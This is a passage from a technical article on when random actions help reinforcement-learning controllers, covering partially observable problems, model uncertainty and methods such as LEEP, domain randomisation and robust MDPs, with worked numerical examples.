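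An older alternative is the Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions come with a variance that grows with distance from the data. PILCO, which Deisenroth and Rasmussen introduced in 2011, used Gaussian processes to learn a robot's dynamics. It included the model's uncertainty in its predictions of whole trials, so it did not optimise the policy as if the model were exact. Exact Gaussian processes are slow on large datasets because the computation grows with the cube of the number of data points. PETS, from 2018, used neural networks instead. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) describes PETS as combining an ensemble of networks that each predict a distribution with simulated trajectories sampled from them.

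Ensembles can miss changes that don't show up in their inputs. If the drone carries a payload that its sensors don't report, its state can look ordinary, and all five networks may agree on the same wrong prediction. The error becomes apparent only a moment later, when the drone sinks further than predicted. Mittag and colleagues tested detectors that use this kind of error. One of their own predicts the change in state from the current state and action, then measures how unlikely the actual change was. It compares that with the usual figure for the same moment in a normal run and averages the result over 20 steps. The comparison is needed because a large prediction error could occur either because the environment has changed or because this part of the task is always hard to predict.

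They compared fifteen detectors on six simulated tasks, with faults such as corrupted observations, failing actuators and altered dynamics. The highest average AUC was 0.958, for a detector that combines this forward prediction with a backward one, from the new state to the old. The forward model alone did about as well and detected faults sooner, so they recommend it. These scores come from different tasks than the entropy scores, so the two sets can't be compared directly. The study also found that comparing late readings with early ones from the same run can mislead tests of any warning signal, including entropy. This comparison made eight of the fifteen detectors appear to find faults in runs that had none, because their readings drifted as the run went on.

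### Using the estimates without random actions

A deterministic policy can use all of these measurements. C51 was built for controllers that take the action with the highest average return, except when exploring. A controller that knows the return distribution can also rank actions by other criteria, such as the average of the worse half of outcomes. This average is 0 for the gamble and 4 for the sure payment, so the controller always takes the sure payment. With an ensemble of critics, a controller can similarly rank actions by their average value minus the critics' disagreement. If tilting into the wind has an average value of 10 with a disagreement of 3, and staying level has an average value of 9 with a disagreement of 0.5, the adjusted values are 7 and 8.5, so the drone always stays level.

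PILCO trained deterministic policies. *Model-Based Policy Gradients with Parameter-Based Exploration by Least-Squares Conditional Density Estimation* (2013) also did, using a learned model of the full distribution of next states. It explored by drawing the policy's parameters at random for each trial, so within a trial the same state always led to the same action. Uncertainty estimates can also be used to decide whether to run a controller at all. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) requires the variance of the critic's estimates to be within a set limit before a policy is deployed in a new environment.

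A designer can make the spread of actions follow uncertainty by measuring the uncertainty outside the policy. In *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026), a separate controller with an ensemble of five value estimates sets the noise of a robot policy during training. At each step, the controller picks one of four noise levels, from 0.12 to 0.42, and applies it at the next step.

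## When does randomness help a controller that cannot see the full state?

Random actions can help a controller that sees only part of the state and has no memory. Suppose a drone's camera shows the same blank wall at two places in a building. The way out is to the left at the first place and to the right at the second. A deterministic memoryless policy has to turn the same way at both. If it turns left, at the second place it flies into a dead end, returns to the same view and turns left again, indefinitely. A policy that picks a direction at random eventually gets out. A controller that remembers its last turn gets out by the second try.

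### States that look alike

A POMDP adds observations to an MDP. In state s, the controller receives observation o with probability q(o|s) but never receives s itself. If two states always produce the same observation, a memoryless policy has to use the same action, or the same action probabilities, in both.

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) describes a decision problem with two states and two actions. In each state, the right action gives a reward of R and moves the system to the other state, while the wrong action gives −R and leaves the state unchanged. Action A is right in the first state and action B is right in the second, but both states look the same to the controller.

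With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a controller that sees the state gets a return of 10. The best deterministic memoryless policy earns 1 on the first step and loses 1 on every later step, for a return of −8. Choosing between A and B with a fair coin at every step gives an expected return of 0. Alternating between A and B gives a return of at least 8, because at worst it starts with the wrong action and loses 1, then earns 1 on every later step.

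All these gaps grow in proportion to R, the size of the rewards. Singh and colleagues therefore conclude that the best stochastic memoryless policy can be arbitrarily better than the best deterministic one, and arbitrarily worse than the best policy for a controller that sees the state.

In a fully observed MDP, a mixed action is worth the weighted average of its actions' values, so it can't beat the best of them. That argument fails here because the value of an action depends on how often the policy chooses it. If the controller picks A with probability p, the system leaves the first state with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, so in the long run it spends a fraction 1 − p of its time in the first state. A then pays R(1 − 2p) on average, and B pays R(2p − 1). The more often the controller picks A, the more time it spends where A is wrong. The average payoff per step is

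−R(1 − 2p)²,

which is −R for either deterministic policy and 0 for a fair coin.

Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, tested an algorithm that learns such probabilities by trial and error. In one queueing task, jobs of three types arrive, and the controller sends each job to one of three servers, each fastest at a different type. The controller sees the job's type but not how full the servers are. The best deterministic policy sends every job to the server fastest at its type. It places 87 per cent of jobs, because half of all jobs are of the first type and the server for that type fills up. The learned policy sends about a quarter of the first-type jobs to the server for the rarest type, and places 95 per cent of all jobs.

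In another of their tasks, a robot on a small grid senses only the walls to its east and west and whether it has reached the goal or a penalty square. The best deterministic memoryless policy earns 0.024 per step, and the learned stochastic one earns about twice that, 0.047. An earlier method with memory had earned 0.12, five times as much as the deterministic policy.

### The short corridor

Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Policy Search*, reproduces an example from Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook. A corridor has three cells, with the goal just beyond the third. The controller starts in the first cell and receives a penalty of 1 for every step until it reaches the goal. In the first and third cells, the actions left and right move the controller in the direction named, except that a wall blocks it from moving left out of the first cell. In the middle cell, the two actions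 are swapped. All three cells look the same to the controller.

A controller that always goes right alternates forever between the first and middle cells, and one that always goes left stays at the wall. Neither deterministic memoryless policy reaches the goal, so the total penalty for each grows without limit.

Now let the controller go right with probability p at every step, and let V₁, V₂ and V₃ be the expected returns from the three cells:

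V₁ = −1 + pV₂ + (1 − p)V₁

V₂ = −1 + pV₁ + (1 − p)V₃

V₃ = −1 + (1 − p)V₂

The first equation gives V₁ = V₂ − 1/p. Putting that and the third equation into the second gives V₂ = −(3 − p)/(p(1 − p)), and so

V₁ = −(4 − 2p)/(p(1 − p)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives p² − 4p + 2 = 0, whose solution between 0 and 1 is p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The expected return is then about −11.7. Choosing left or right with equal probability does almost as well, at −12. Many learning algorithms instead settle on one action and take a random one a tenth of the time. A controller that does this gets about −44 if it settles on right, and so goes right with probability 0.95, or about −82 if it settles on left, and so goes right with probability 0.05.

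A deterministic policy that counts its steps can go right, left, right and reach the goal in three steps, for a return of −3. Remembering only the last action and choosing the opposite gives the same sequence, so one bit of memory is enough to finish almost nine steps sooner, on average, than the best random policy. The corridor has no noise, and the controller only lacks knowledge of which cell it is in, which it could work out from its own past actions.

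### Memory in place of randomness

If all of a random policy's coin tosses were made before the run started, they would form a fixed list of actions, such as right, right, left, right. Running the policy is therefore equivalent to picking one of these lists at random. Its expected return is the average of the lists' returns, so at least one list does as well as the average, and a controller that can follow a list has no reason to pick one at random. In the corridor, the best random policy takes about 11.7 steps on average, but about one run in seven begins with right, left, right and arrives in three.

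The same argument works for any controller that remembers everything it has observed and done. A given history can occur only once in a run, so the designer can fix in advance which action follows each history. *Randomness for Free* uses this reasoning to show that deterministic policies can do as well as randomized ones in POMDPs where the objective is the probability of success, and *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) shows the same for expected discounted return.

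The controller doesn't need to store the whole history. It can keep a *belief state*, which is the probability of each hidden state given everything observed and done so far. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ q(o|s′) × Σ p(s′|s, a) b(s),

where the sum runs over the possible previous states s. Suppose that each move in the corridor fails one time in ten and leaves the controller where it was. After right and then left, the belief is 10 per cent for the first cell, 9 per cent for the middle and 81 per cent for the third. Going right now reaches the goal with probability 0.73. If the run hasn't ended, that is an observation too, and it changes the belief to roughly a third for each cell. The next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the new observation, so the belief serves as the state of a new, fully observed MDP. The best action is again a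 deterministic function of that state.

Sinha and Mahajan prove that for any fixed, limited memory, deterministic policies can do as well as stochastic ones if both may change from step to step. Randomness can therefore help only if the policy must also stay the same over time.

*Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) gives an example in which a controller benefits from a clock but not from randomness. The controller moves along a row of numbered cells and sees only whether its cell is odd or even. One action is correct in cells 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, and the other is correct in the remaining cells. A correct choice earns a reward of 1 and advances the controller, while a mistake earns −1 and sends it back to the start. The highest possible return is 10. The best deterministic memoryless policy gets 4.02, and a search over stochastic ones found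 no appreciable improvement. Deterministic policies that repeat a cycle of three rules get 7.48, and those with a cycle of nine get 9.61. Longer cycles aren't always better, as a cycle of four gets only 6.18.

The second example shows how a clock can store information. A sign at the start indicates whether the controller should turn up or down at the end of a long corridor of identical cells. A controller that keeps only a window of recent observations needs a window longer than the corridor, but a three-step clock works for any length. The controller sets off at once if the sign indicates up and waits one step if it indicates down. It then moves for two steps out of every three, so it can work out which way to turn from the clock reading when it arrives.

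In some problems, memory can't replace randomness. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) studies controllers with several goals and gives an example with no environment noise in which no deterministic policy can achieve certain combinations of average payoffs, however much memory it has. Without noise, a deterministic policy produces the same run every time, so it can't average over different runs.

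### How much randomness is enough?

The best amount of randomness depends on the problem. Sinha and colleagues construct a POMDP with three hidden states and no useful observations. One action gives a reward of −1, 0 or 2, depending on the state, and the other always gives −0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy that can't change over time takes the second action with probability about 0.39.

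A cruder mixture often gives most of the benefit, as the fair coin does in the corridor. *Strengthening Deterministic Policies for POMDPs* (Winterer, Wimmer and colleagues, 2020) compares three grades of randomisation in controllers meant to be simple enough to check against formal specifications. "Pure" policies take one action for each observation. "Light" policies may also choose evenly among all available actions, and "heavy" policies may choose evenly among any subset of them. The method can also add memory by giving states that look the same different labels when the previous observation and action distinguish them. In the table of selected results, the first row gives the probability of success and the other rows give a discounted reward. The last column comes from solvers that use belief states.

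| Task | Pure | Light | Heavy | Pure with added memory | Belief-state solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a trap | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| Grid with a reward | 0.22 | 0.41 | 3.0 | 0.22 | 3.55 |
| Cheese maze | 0.62 | 1.2 | 1.84 | 3.34 | 3.40 |
| Space shuttle | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 31.25 | 31.25 |

In the grid with a trap, all the ordinary cells look alike. The pure policy always moves right and reaches the goal from only three of them. The heavy policy moves right or down with equal probability and usually reaches the goal. The shuttle carries goods between two stations and sees a station only when facing it, so it needs to know which one comes next. Randomness doesn't help there, but a little memory lets a deterministic policy match the belief-state solver. In the two grids, adding memory did not improve the pure policies, but it raised the results to 0.88 and 3.55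 when the method started from light policies.

Montúfar, Rauh and Ay, in *Uncertainty and Stochasticity of Optimal Policies*, bound the randomness a memoryless policy needs to maximise its long-run average reward. If an observation could come from at most k hidden states, some optimal policy randomises among at most k actions after that observation. Where an observation identifies the state, k is 1 and the policy can be deterministic there, even if other observations are ambiguous. A drone that recognises most of a building would need random actions only in front of blank walls it can't tell apart. The bound can't be improved in general, because some problems need all k actions. It is much less restrictive for a sensor reading that fits thousands of positions.

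The actions in the mixture needn't be the ones the controller would choose if it knew the state. Montúfar and colleagues point out that if an action would be catastrophic in one of the possible states, the best policy may avoid it altogether and take more cautious actions that aren't the best choice in any of those states.

Randomness helps a controller that can't see the full state only if its actions affect which hidden states it later encounters. Montúfar and colleagues show that a controller with no useful observations can be deterministic if the long-run share of time the system spends in each state is the same whichever action it repeats. Mixing actions then doesn't change those shares either, so each action has a fixed average value. The value of a mixture is a weighted average of these values, which can't exceed the value of the best single action.

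Randomness can greatly reduce the memory a controller needs if it only has to have some chance of reaching a target. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) shows that a random memoryless policy is enough for this goal, while a deterministic one may need as many memory settings as there are states, up to a constant factor. This saving can disappear if the controller must reach the target with probability 1. For some problems of this kind, even random policies need memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

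### Controllers with learned memory

Exact belief states are rarely practical for a learned controller. They require a model of the environment, and Sinha and Mahajan note that updating them can be too slow for the computers on board a robot. Designers usually train a recurrent network instead. It carries a set of numbers h from one step to the next, updates them with each observation and computes the action from them:

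hₜ = φ(hₜ₋₁, oₜ), aₜ = π(hₜ).

*Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) describes the standard interpretation, in which h approximates the belief state. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) lists the common designs, from LSTM and GRU networks to newer state-space models. A simpler option is to feed the policy the last few observations together. The wind estimator described earlier does a similar job for one hidden quantity.

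If the memory state h captured everything relevant in the history, a deterministic policy could do as well as any stochastic one. A trained network only approximates this, so two situations that need different actions can still produce nearly the same h, though better memory makes this less common. Sinha and Mahajan's results do not rule out that random actions help in such cases.

A noisier environment can make memory less useful without giving the controller a reason to act at random. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that simple recurrent networks can track the hidden state well when its changes are nearly deterministic. In a two-state example where the state is redrawn at random at every step, past observations carry no information about the current state, so the best estimate uses only the current observation. Random actions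 wouldn't help there either if the controller can't influence the draw.

Adding memory also doesn't guarantee that training will find a better policy. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) studies a controller that observes a velocity but not a slowly varying force acting on it, much like a drone in unmeasured wind. In its experiments, adding memory had no effect beyond what adjusting the learning algorithm's lookahead had already produced.

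Some designers still prefer memoryless policies because they take little computation to run. van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, note that finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for all large problems. They add that earlier experiments often favoured stochastic memoryless policies, but more recent results cast doubt on how general this is. Their algorithm searches for deterministic policies, which they consider especially suitable where predictability and safety matter. It allows a different rule at each time step and improves one step's rule at a time, because changing the rule at one step alters which hidden states are likely later. The expected return never falls during the search, but the result may be only locally best.

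## When does randomness help a controller whose model of the environment may be wrong?

A controller trained on limited data can encounter a situation it handles badly. If its policy is deterministic and memoryless, it will make the same mistake every time it returns to that situation. Random actions can prevent this repetition, as they do for a drone that can't tell two blank walls apart. But a controller that detects its mistake and switches to a different action usually does better, even without randomness.

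### Ignorance as hidden state

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, show that limited training data can make even a fully observed task partly hidden. Suppose a drone has trained in 200 buildings and now has to fly through a new one. Many possible environments fit everything that happened in training but differ in how the new building will respond to the drone's actions. The *epistemic POMDP* models the drone's situation as follows:

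1. Start with a probability distribution over environments and update it on the training data D. The result, P(M|D), gives the probability of each environment M that the data still allow.
2. At the start of each episode, draw one environment from P(M|D) and keep it until the episode ends.
3. Show the controller the full state s of that environment, but not which environment it is.

The hidden state is the pair (M, s), of which the controller sees only s. A policy's return in this POMDP is its average over the possible environments:

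J(π) = E[J_M(π)], with M drawn from P(M|D).

If the initial distribution over environments was right, this is also the policy's expected return at test time. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP is therefore the one that generalises best on average. Computing it exactly is intractable in all but the simplest problems.

The sensors in such a task may capture everything the controller needs. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. A hand-drawn map marks the enclosure, so the robot's input contains the answer. The robot can also peek through the windows, which finds the otters 95 per cent of the time in any zoo. In training, the robot can learn to read every map it is given, so training favours using the map. In new zoos, peeking is better if the robot misreads more than 5 per cent of the maps. The robot can choose to peek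 without acting randomly, so a good response to model uncertainty can be deterministic.

### Guessing a label more than once

In another of their tasks, the controller has to guess an image's label. Each wrong guess gets a penalty of 1, and the controller keeps guessing at the same image until it is right. With unlimited training data, it could always guess right the first time. Suppose instead that the data are limited and that, given those data, a new image has label A with probability 0.7, B with 0.2 and C with 0.1.

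If a memoryless policy picks label i with probability πᵢ, and i is the right label, it makes 1/πᵢ − 1 wrong guesses on average. Averaging over the labels gives

Σ pᵢ/πᵢ − 1,

where pᵢ is the probability that label i is right. At the minimum, pᵢ/πᵢ² is the same for every label, so the best memoryless policy guesses in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities. Here it picks A, B and C about 52, 28 and 20 per cent of the time.

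| Rule | What it remembers | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess A | Nothing | No limit |
| Guess all three equally often | Nothing | 2 |
| Guess in proportion to the probabilities | Nothing | 2 |
| Guess in proportion to their square roots | Nothing | 1.56 |
| Guess A, then guess at random | Whether it has already guessed | 0.9 |
| Guess A, then B, then C | Its previous guesses | 0.4 |

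A controller that always guesses A never succeeds in the 30 per cent of cases where A is wrong. Guessing in proportion to the probabilities is no better than guessing evenly, whatever the probabilities are. The square-root rule does better because it picks A more often than even guessing does, while still trying B and C often enough to find them reasonably soon. The spread of its guesses depends on what the controller doesn't know, which is rarely true of the spread in trained policies. Even so, the rule picks A only 52 per cent of the time, and an operator who read that figure as the controller's confidence in A would underestimate the true value of 70 per cent.

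Randomness helps here only because later guesses count. If only the first guess mattered, always guessing A would be best. Ghosh and colleagues' formula for the expected return implies that always guessing A remains the best memoryless policy until the discount factor γ reaches about 0.47.

The experiment ran this task on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images with ten labels. It trained DQN, an algorithm that learns action values and takes the action with the highest one, on 10,000 images, with up to 20 guesses per image. The training data included every possible guess for every training image, so poor exploration can't explain DQN's failures. On new images, DQN either guessed right at once or repeated the same wrong label until it ran out of guesses. A version that guessed at random after a first wrong guess did better on new images, as did one that tried the labels in order of probability.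 All three did equally well on the training images. Both of the better versions use memory, so the experiment shows that changing the guess after a mistake helps, but it doesn't test a random policy without memory.

### Randomness in the right places

As in other POMDPs, the best policy generally uses memory, and the best memoryless policy is generally stochastic. Ghosh and colleagues construct examples where plausible shortcuts fail.

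One shortcut is to find a policy that is optimal in almost every environment consistent with the data. Suppose the action "switch" gives a reward of 1 per step in 99 per cent of these environments and −199 in the rest, while "stay" always gives 0. Always switching is optimal in 99 per cent of the environments, but its average reward is −1 per step. Choosing between the two actions by coin toss at each step raises the average to −0.5, but always staying raises it to 0, so this is a weak argument for randomness.

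Combining the best policies for each environment can fail too. Suppose there are two equally likely environments, A and B, and a controller can stay or make one of two switches. The first switch gives a reward of 1 in A and −2 in B, and the second does the reverse. Staying gives 0 and is the best memoryless policy, although it isn't the best action in either environment. A controller that remembers its rewards can try one switch, learn which environment it is in, and use the better switch from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected return is 8.5.

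Adding entropy everywhere is another shortcut that can fail badly. Suppose a drone in a branching tunnel turns left or right at each of 50 junctions. The exit is equally likely to be at the far left end or the far right end, and every other end sends the drone back to the start. The best memoryless policy chooses left or right at random at the first junction and then keeps turning the same way, so each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2. If the drone also takes a wrong turn 10 per cent of the time at each later junction, only about one attempt in 350 succeeds, and the average number of attempts needed grows without limit as the tunnel gets longer. A deterministic memoryless policy always ends up in the same place, so it finds the exit in at most one of the two environments. With memory, the drone can try the far left and then the far right, so it needs at most two attempts.

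An entropy bonus gives the right amount of randomness in some special cases. At a temperature of 1, a maximum-entropy policy picks label i in proportion to exp(rᵢ), where rᵢ is the value it has learned for that label. This matches the square-root rule if rᵢ is half the logarithm of pᵢ, up to a constant, but ordinary training doesn't ensure this. Ghosh and colleagues argue that a controller in a maze should instead act deterministically where the maze resembles its training mazes, and explore at random where it doesn't.

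### LEEP

Their algorithm, Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP (LEEP), approximates this behaviour by training several policies on different samples of the data:

1. Draw levels at random from the training set, with replacement, to make four overlapping sets. Each set stands in for one environment that the data allow.
2. Train a separate policy on each set with PPO.
3. Combine the policies. For each action, take the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescale these numbers so that they add up to 1.
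4. During training, penalise each policy for differing from the combined one.
5. Use the combined policy at test time.

If all four policies turn left, the combined policy does too. If three turn left and one turns right, it picks each direction half the time, whereas averaging their probabilities would make it turn left 75 per cent of the time. The penalty matters because good scores on the separate sets are useful only if a single policy can imitate all four. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the combined policy's return is at least the average return of the separate policies minus a term that grows with their distance from the combined policy.

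Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on Procgen, a set of video games that generate new levels automatically. For each of four games, they trained policies on 200 levels and tested them on levels from the game's full range. They report that, over five training runs per game, LEEP beat PPO on Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it on BigFish. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, a doctoral thesis by Rahme (2022), one of the LEEP paper's lead authors, gives test scores after 25 million training steps, when LEEP and PPO tied on Dodgeball.

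| Game | PPO | PPO with a memory of the level so far | LEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.11 | 5.25 | 6.53 |
| Heist | 2.84 | 2.83 | 3.73 |
| BigFish | 3.89 | 2.74 | 4.16 |
| Dodgeball | 1.68 | 1.57 | 1.69 |

The version with memory includes a recurrent network that learns to identify the training level with over 99 per cent accuracy, but this version did no better than plain PPO. The controller can already see the whole level, so the network's output added no information, and the controller could master the training levels without learning to recover from a mistake. Memory helps with model uncertainty only if using it improves the controller's performance during training.

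Both the ensemble and the penalty contribute to LEEP's performance. On Maze, the score rose from 5.11 with one policy to 5.85 with two, 6.53 with four and 6.91 with eight, but four policies without the penalty scored 5.78. Taking the highest of the policies' probabilities worked better than averaging them. When trained on only 50 Maze levels, PPO ended up worse than the random policy it started from, but LEEP didn't.

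These results don't show how much random actions contributed. The PPO baseline was stochastic too, and had an entropy bonus. None of the variations made LEEP always take its most probable action, a test that would have separated the effect of randomness from the effect of combining four policies.

### Later work on unfamiliar tasks

LEEP's gains on Maze and Heist now look modest. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) call these the hardest Procgen games for generalisation. They write that methods had barely improved on a random walk in them until recent work trained agents to explore. Their own controllers are networks with memory that learn to imitate human players' moves. Some players saw the whole maze, while others saw only their immediate surroundings and had to search. The recordings contained the full image in both cases.

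Both networks scored close to the maximum on the 200 training levels. On new levels, the network that copied the searching players kept improving during training, while the other got slightly worse. Searching players took about 52 moves per maze, compared with 29 for players who saw everything, so their recordings contained more data. But the network that copied the players who saw everything still overfitted when the researchers added enough of their recordings to match the total number of moves.

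They found the same with a real robot that inserts pegs into holes. After training on a square and a star, a robot that copied fully informed operators inserted a plus-shaped peg in 20 per cent of attempts and an ellipse in 17 per cent. When the operators couldn't see the shape of the hole and had to feel for it, the success rates rose to 100 and 96 per cent. The robot needed to copy a way of searching, and the theory behind the method assumes that the expert's actions are a deterministic function of what the expert has seen and done so far.

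Ensembles can also improve generalisation without random actions. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, train new networks to copy a finished policy and then average their outputs. Their proof assumes deterministic policies, and it bounds the loss from using a finite ensemble by a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of networks. In one experiment, a simulated arm trained with its shoulder in four positions around a target and then had to reach the target from any angle. One network got a test return of 0.78, ten got 0.86 and a hundred got 0.98. More varied training helped more than a larger ensemble, as a single network trained on eight positions got 1.11.

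The same questions come up with language models. In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary reinforcement learning lets a model do well by memorising its training answers and gives it no incentive to try an approach and switch if it fails. Their method keeps several candidate answers and lowers the weight of those that don't fit the rewards seen so far. On mathematics problems it outperformed GRPO, a standard training method, and used up to 50 per cent fewer tokens.

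### Training in many simulators

A designer who can't calculate which environments are consistent with the data can choose a range of them by hand. In *domain randomisation*, a controller trains in a simulator whose properties, such as mass, friction or lighting, change at random between episodes. The randomness is in the simulator, so the finished policy can be deterministic. As in the epistemic POMDP, the goal is the best average return over a distribution of environments, but here the designer picks the distribution.

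The survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) traces the use of randomised simulation in robotics. In 2017, one group trained an object detector only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. That year, Sadeghi and Levine flew a real quadrotor with a policy trained in randomised simulated scenes. In 2019, OpenAI widened the ranges of its random simulation parameters as its policy improved, and the policy learned to manipulate a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand. Other methods adjust these ranges until simulated runs match real ones.

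Varying the properties of a simulated robot even slightly during training can help. *GzDRL* (2026), which presents a system for training robots in simulation, compares two policies for a quadrotor balancing a pendulum. One trained with fixed properties, and the other with mass, inertia and motor response times that varied by up to 10 per cent. The second scored slightly lower during training, 398 against 428, but higher over 1,000 test episodes with varied properties, 643 against 440.

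A single memoryless policy can't always cope with the whole range, however. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give a one-line example:

x′ = ax + u, where a is either 1.1 or −1.1.

Without control, each step multiplies the error x by a, which is either 1.1 or −1.1, so the error grows in size by 10 per cent. A controller that sets its input to u = kx changes the multiplier to a + k. The error then shrinks only if k is between −2.1 and −0.1 when a = 1.1, or between 0.1 and 2.1 when a = −1.1, so no fixed k works for both.

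Choosing k at random doesn't solve the problem. If k has mean m and variance v, the squared error is multiplied on average by

(a + m)² + v.

For at least one of the two values of a, this is 1.21 or more, so the expected squared error keeps growing. The randomness only adds v. A wrong command here makes the error larger at every later step, whereas a wrong guess in the guessing task adds a loss of 1 and doesn't affect the next guess.

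Fujinami and colleagues show that a deterministic controller with one step of memory can stabilise both systems by setting u to −0.21 times the previous state. In the long run, the error shrinks by about 15 per cent per step, whichever value a has. The controller applies the same fixed rule to both systems and never identifies which one it is controlling.

They train these controllers by gradually lengthening the memory. They prove that training finds the best controller for a given memory length if the sampled systems are similar enough and the starting controller stabilises them all. They note that the similarity condition may be stricter than necessary, because it excludes some sets of systems that a single controller could stabilise.

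### Adapting during the run

A controller can also learn which environment it is in. In the example above, it could do nothing for one step. The error would change from x to ax, so the controller could calculate a. It could then remove the error completely by setting u to −a times the current error. With gusts, it would need more steps to estimate a. A drone could estimate an unknown payload in the same way.

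Designers can give a policy explicit estimates of the robot's physical properties or leave the estimation to the network's memory. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) compares ordinary domain randomisation with a policy that receives these estimates from a second network. It also cites experiments in which too much randomisation made transfer to a real robot worse. An adaptive policy may work with a wider range of randomisation, because it can change its behaviour to suit different conditions.

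In *VIRAL* (2025), a system for humanoid robots that walk and handle objects, policies that used a history of observations consistently beat one that used only the current observation, and longer histories helped further. Removing all the visual randomisation from training cut the success rate by 35 per cent. That test was run in a simulator with the randomisation switched on, so it doesn't measure the benefit on a real robot.

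In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) give the clearest evidence for long memory. They used PPO to train one policy on a wide variety of automatically generated legged and wheeled robots, then tested it on simulations of ten real robots it had never controlled. The score is the distance covered towards a goal, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Average score on the ten robots |
|---|---|
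| LocoFormer, from the start | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| Short memory, but given the robot's dimensions | 0.78 |
| Recurrent network (GRU), same training | 0.37 |
| Separate policy trained on each robot | 0.99 |

The practice helped most on a two-legged robot without ankles, raising the score from 0.87 to 0.96. The policy with a short memory scored 0.07 on that robot, even though it was given the robot's dimensions. The recurrent network's low average shows that the design of the memory matters too. The comparison varies memory but not the randomness of the actions, so it can't rule out an extra benefit from randomness.

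On real robots, LocoFormer kept walking after the researchers locked one knee, a fault it hadn't trained on. When it couldn't adapt in time and fell, it kept its memory of the fall and did better on the next attempt. Learning from a fall and finding the right action by random trial both require that the robot survive its first mistake. A drone that might crash on its first attempt needs a policy that is safe before it has learned anything about its environment.

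## What does randomness gain against the worst case?

Choosing actions at random can raise the average return that a controller can guarantee, even if it observes the whole state. This helps when no single set of conditions is bad for all of the controller's actions. Suppose a drone can leave a courtyard by two passages and wind is blocking one, but the designer doesn't know which. A drone that always takes the same passage may fail every time. If it picks one by coin toss, it has an even chance of getting out, whichever passage the wind blocks.

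### A game against the environment

In the game of matching pennies, two players each put down a coin with heads or tails facing up. The first player wins 1 if the coins match and 0 if they don't. If the second player knows that the first always shows heads, they will show tails, and the first player will win nothing. If the first player shows heads with probability x, the second player can limit the first's average winnings to the smaller of x and 1 − x. That limit is largest at x = 1/2, so flipping a fair coin to choose a side guarantees the first player an average of 1/2, even if the second player knows they are choosing this way.

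A robust MDP is a similar game. The designer picks a policy π, and then an imaginary adversary who knows π picks the transition probabilities P from a set 𝒫, so as to make the expected return R(π, P) as low as possible. The designer looks for the policy that achieves

max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) ].

The set usually comes from data. For example, it might contain all transition probabilities within some margin of the observed frequencies. Grand-Clément points out that if the set has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true probabilities, the policy has at least a 95 per cent chance of achieving its guaranteed return or better.

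### Four policies for one unknown

The earlier example, with a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0, becomes a robust MDP if the designer doesn't know the odds that each action leads to the good state. Suppose one action always leads to the good state and the other to the bad one, and the controller then returns to the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, a controller that knew the right action would get a discounted return of 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.74.

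| Policy | Return if the first action is right | Return if the second action is right | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the first action | 4.74 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin at every visit | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Try the first action, then keep to whichever is right | 4.74 | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| Toss a coin once, then keep to whichever is right | 4.29 | 4.29 | 4.29 |

Memory helps more than randomness here. A controller that learns from its first result loses at most one reward of 0.9, and the coin toss halves that loss on average. No policy can guarantee more than 4.29, because if the adversary also tossed a coin to decide which action was right, every policy's first choice would be wrong half the time.

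The last two policies both average 4.29 across the two cases. A designer who considers the cases equally likely and wants the best average, as in the epistemic POMDP, therefore gains nothing from the coin. If the controller has memory, randomness helps only when the designer can't or won't assign odds to the possible models.

The coin doesn't improve the worst single run either. Each run of the last policy returns 4.74 or 3.84, and 4.29 is the average over many coin tosses. A designer who cares about the worst single run rather than the worst average would get the same 3.84 from the deterministic policy that learns.

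### What the adversary may change

The value of learning in this example depends on the adversary having to pick one of two extremes and stick to it. As before, p is the probability that the first action leads to the good state, and the second action leads there with probability 1 − p. The next table shows what happens when the adversary has more freedom.

| What the adversary may do | Best deterministic memoryless policy | Coin at every visit | Deterministic policy with memory | Best possible |
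|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix p at 0 or 1 in advance | 0 | 2.37 | 3.84 | 4.29 |
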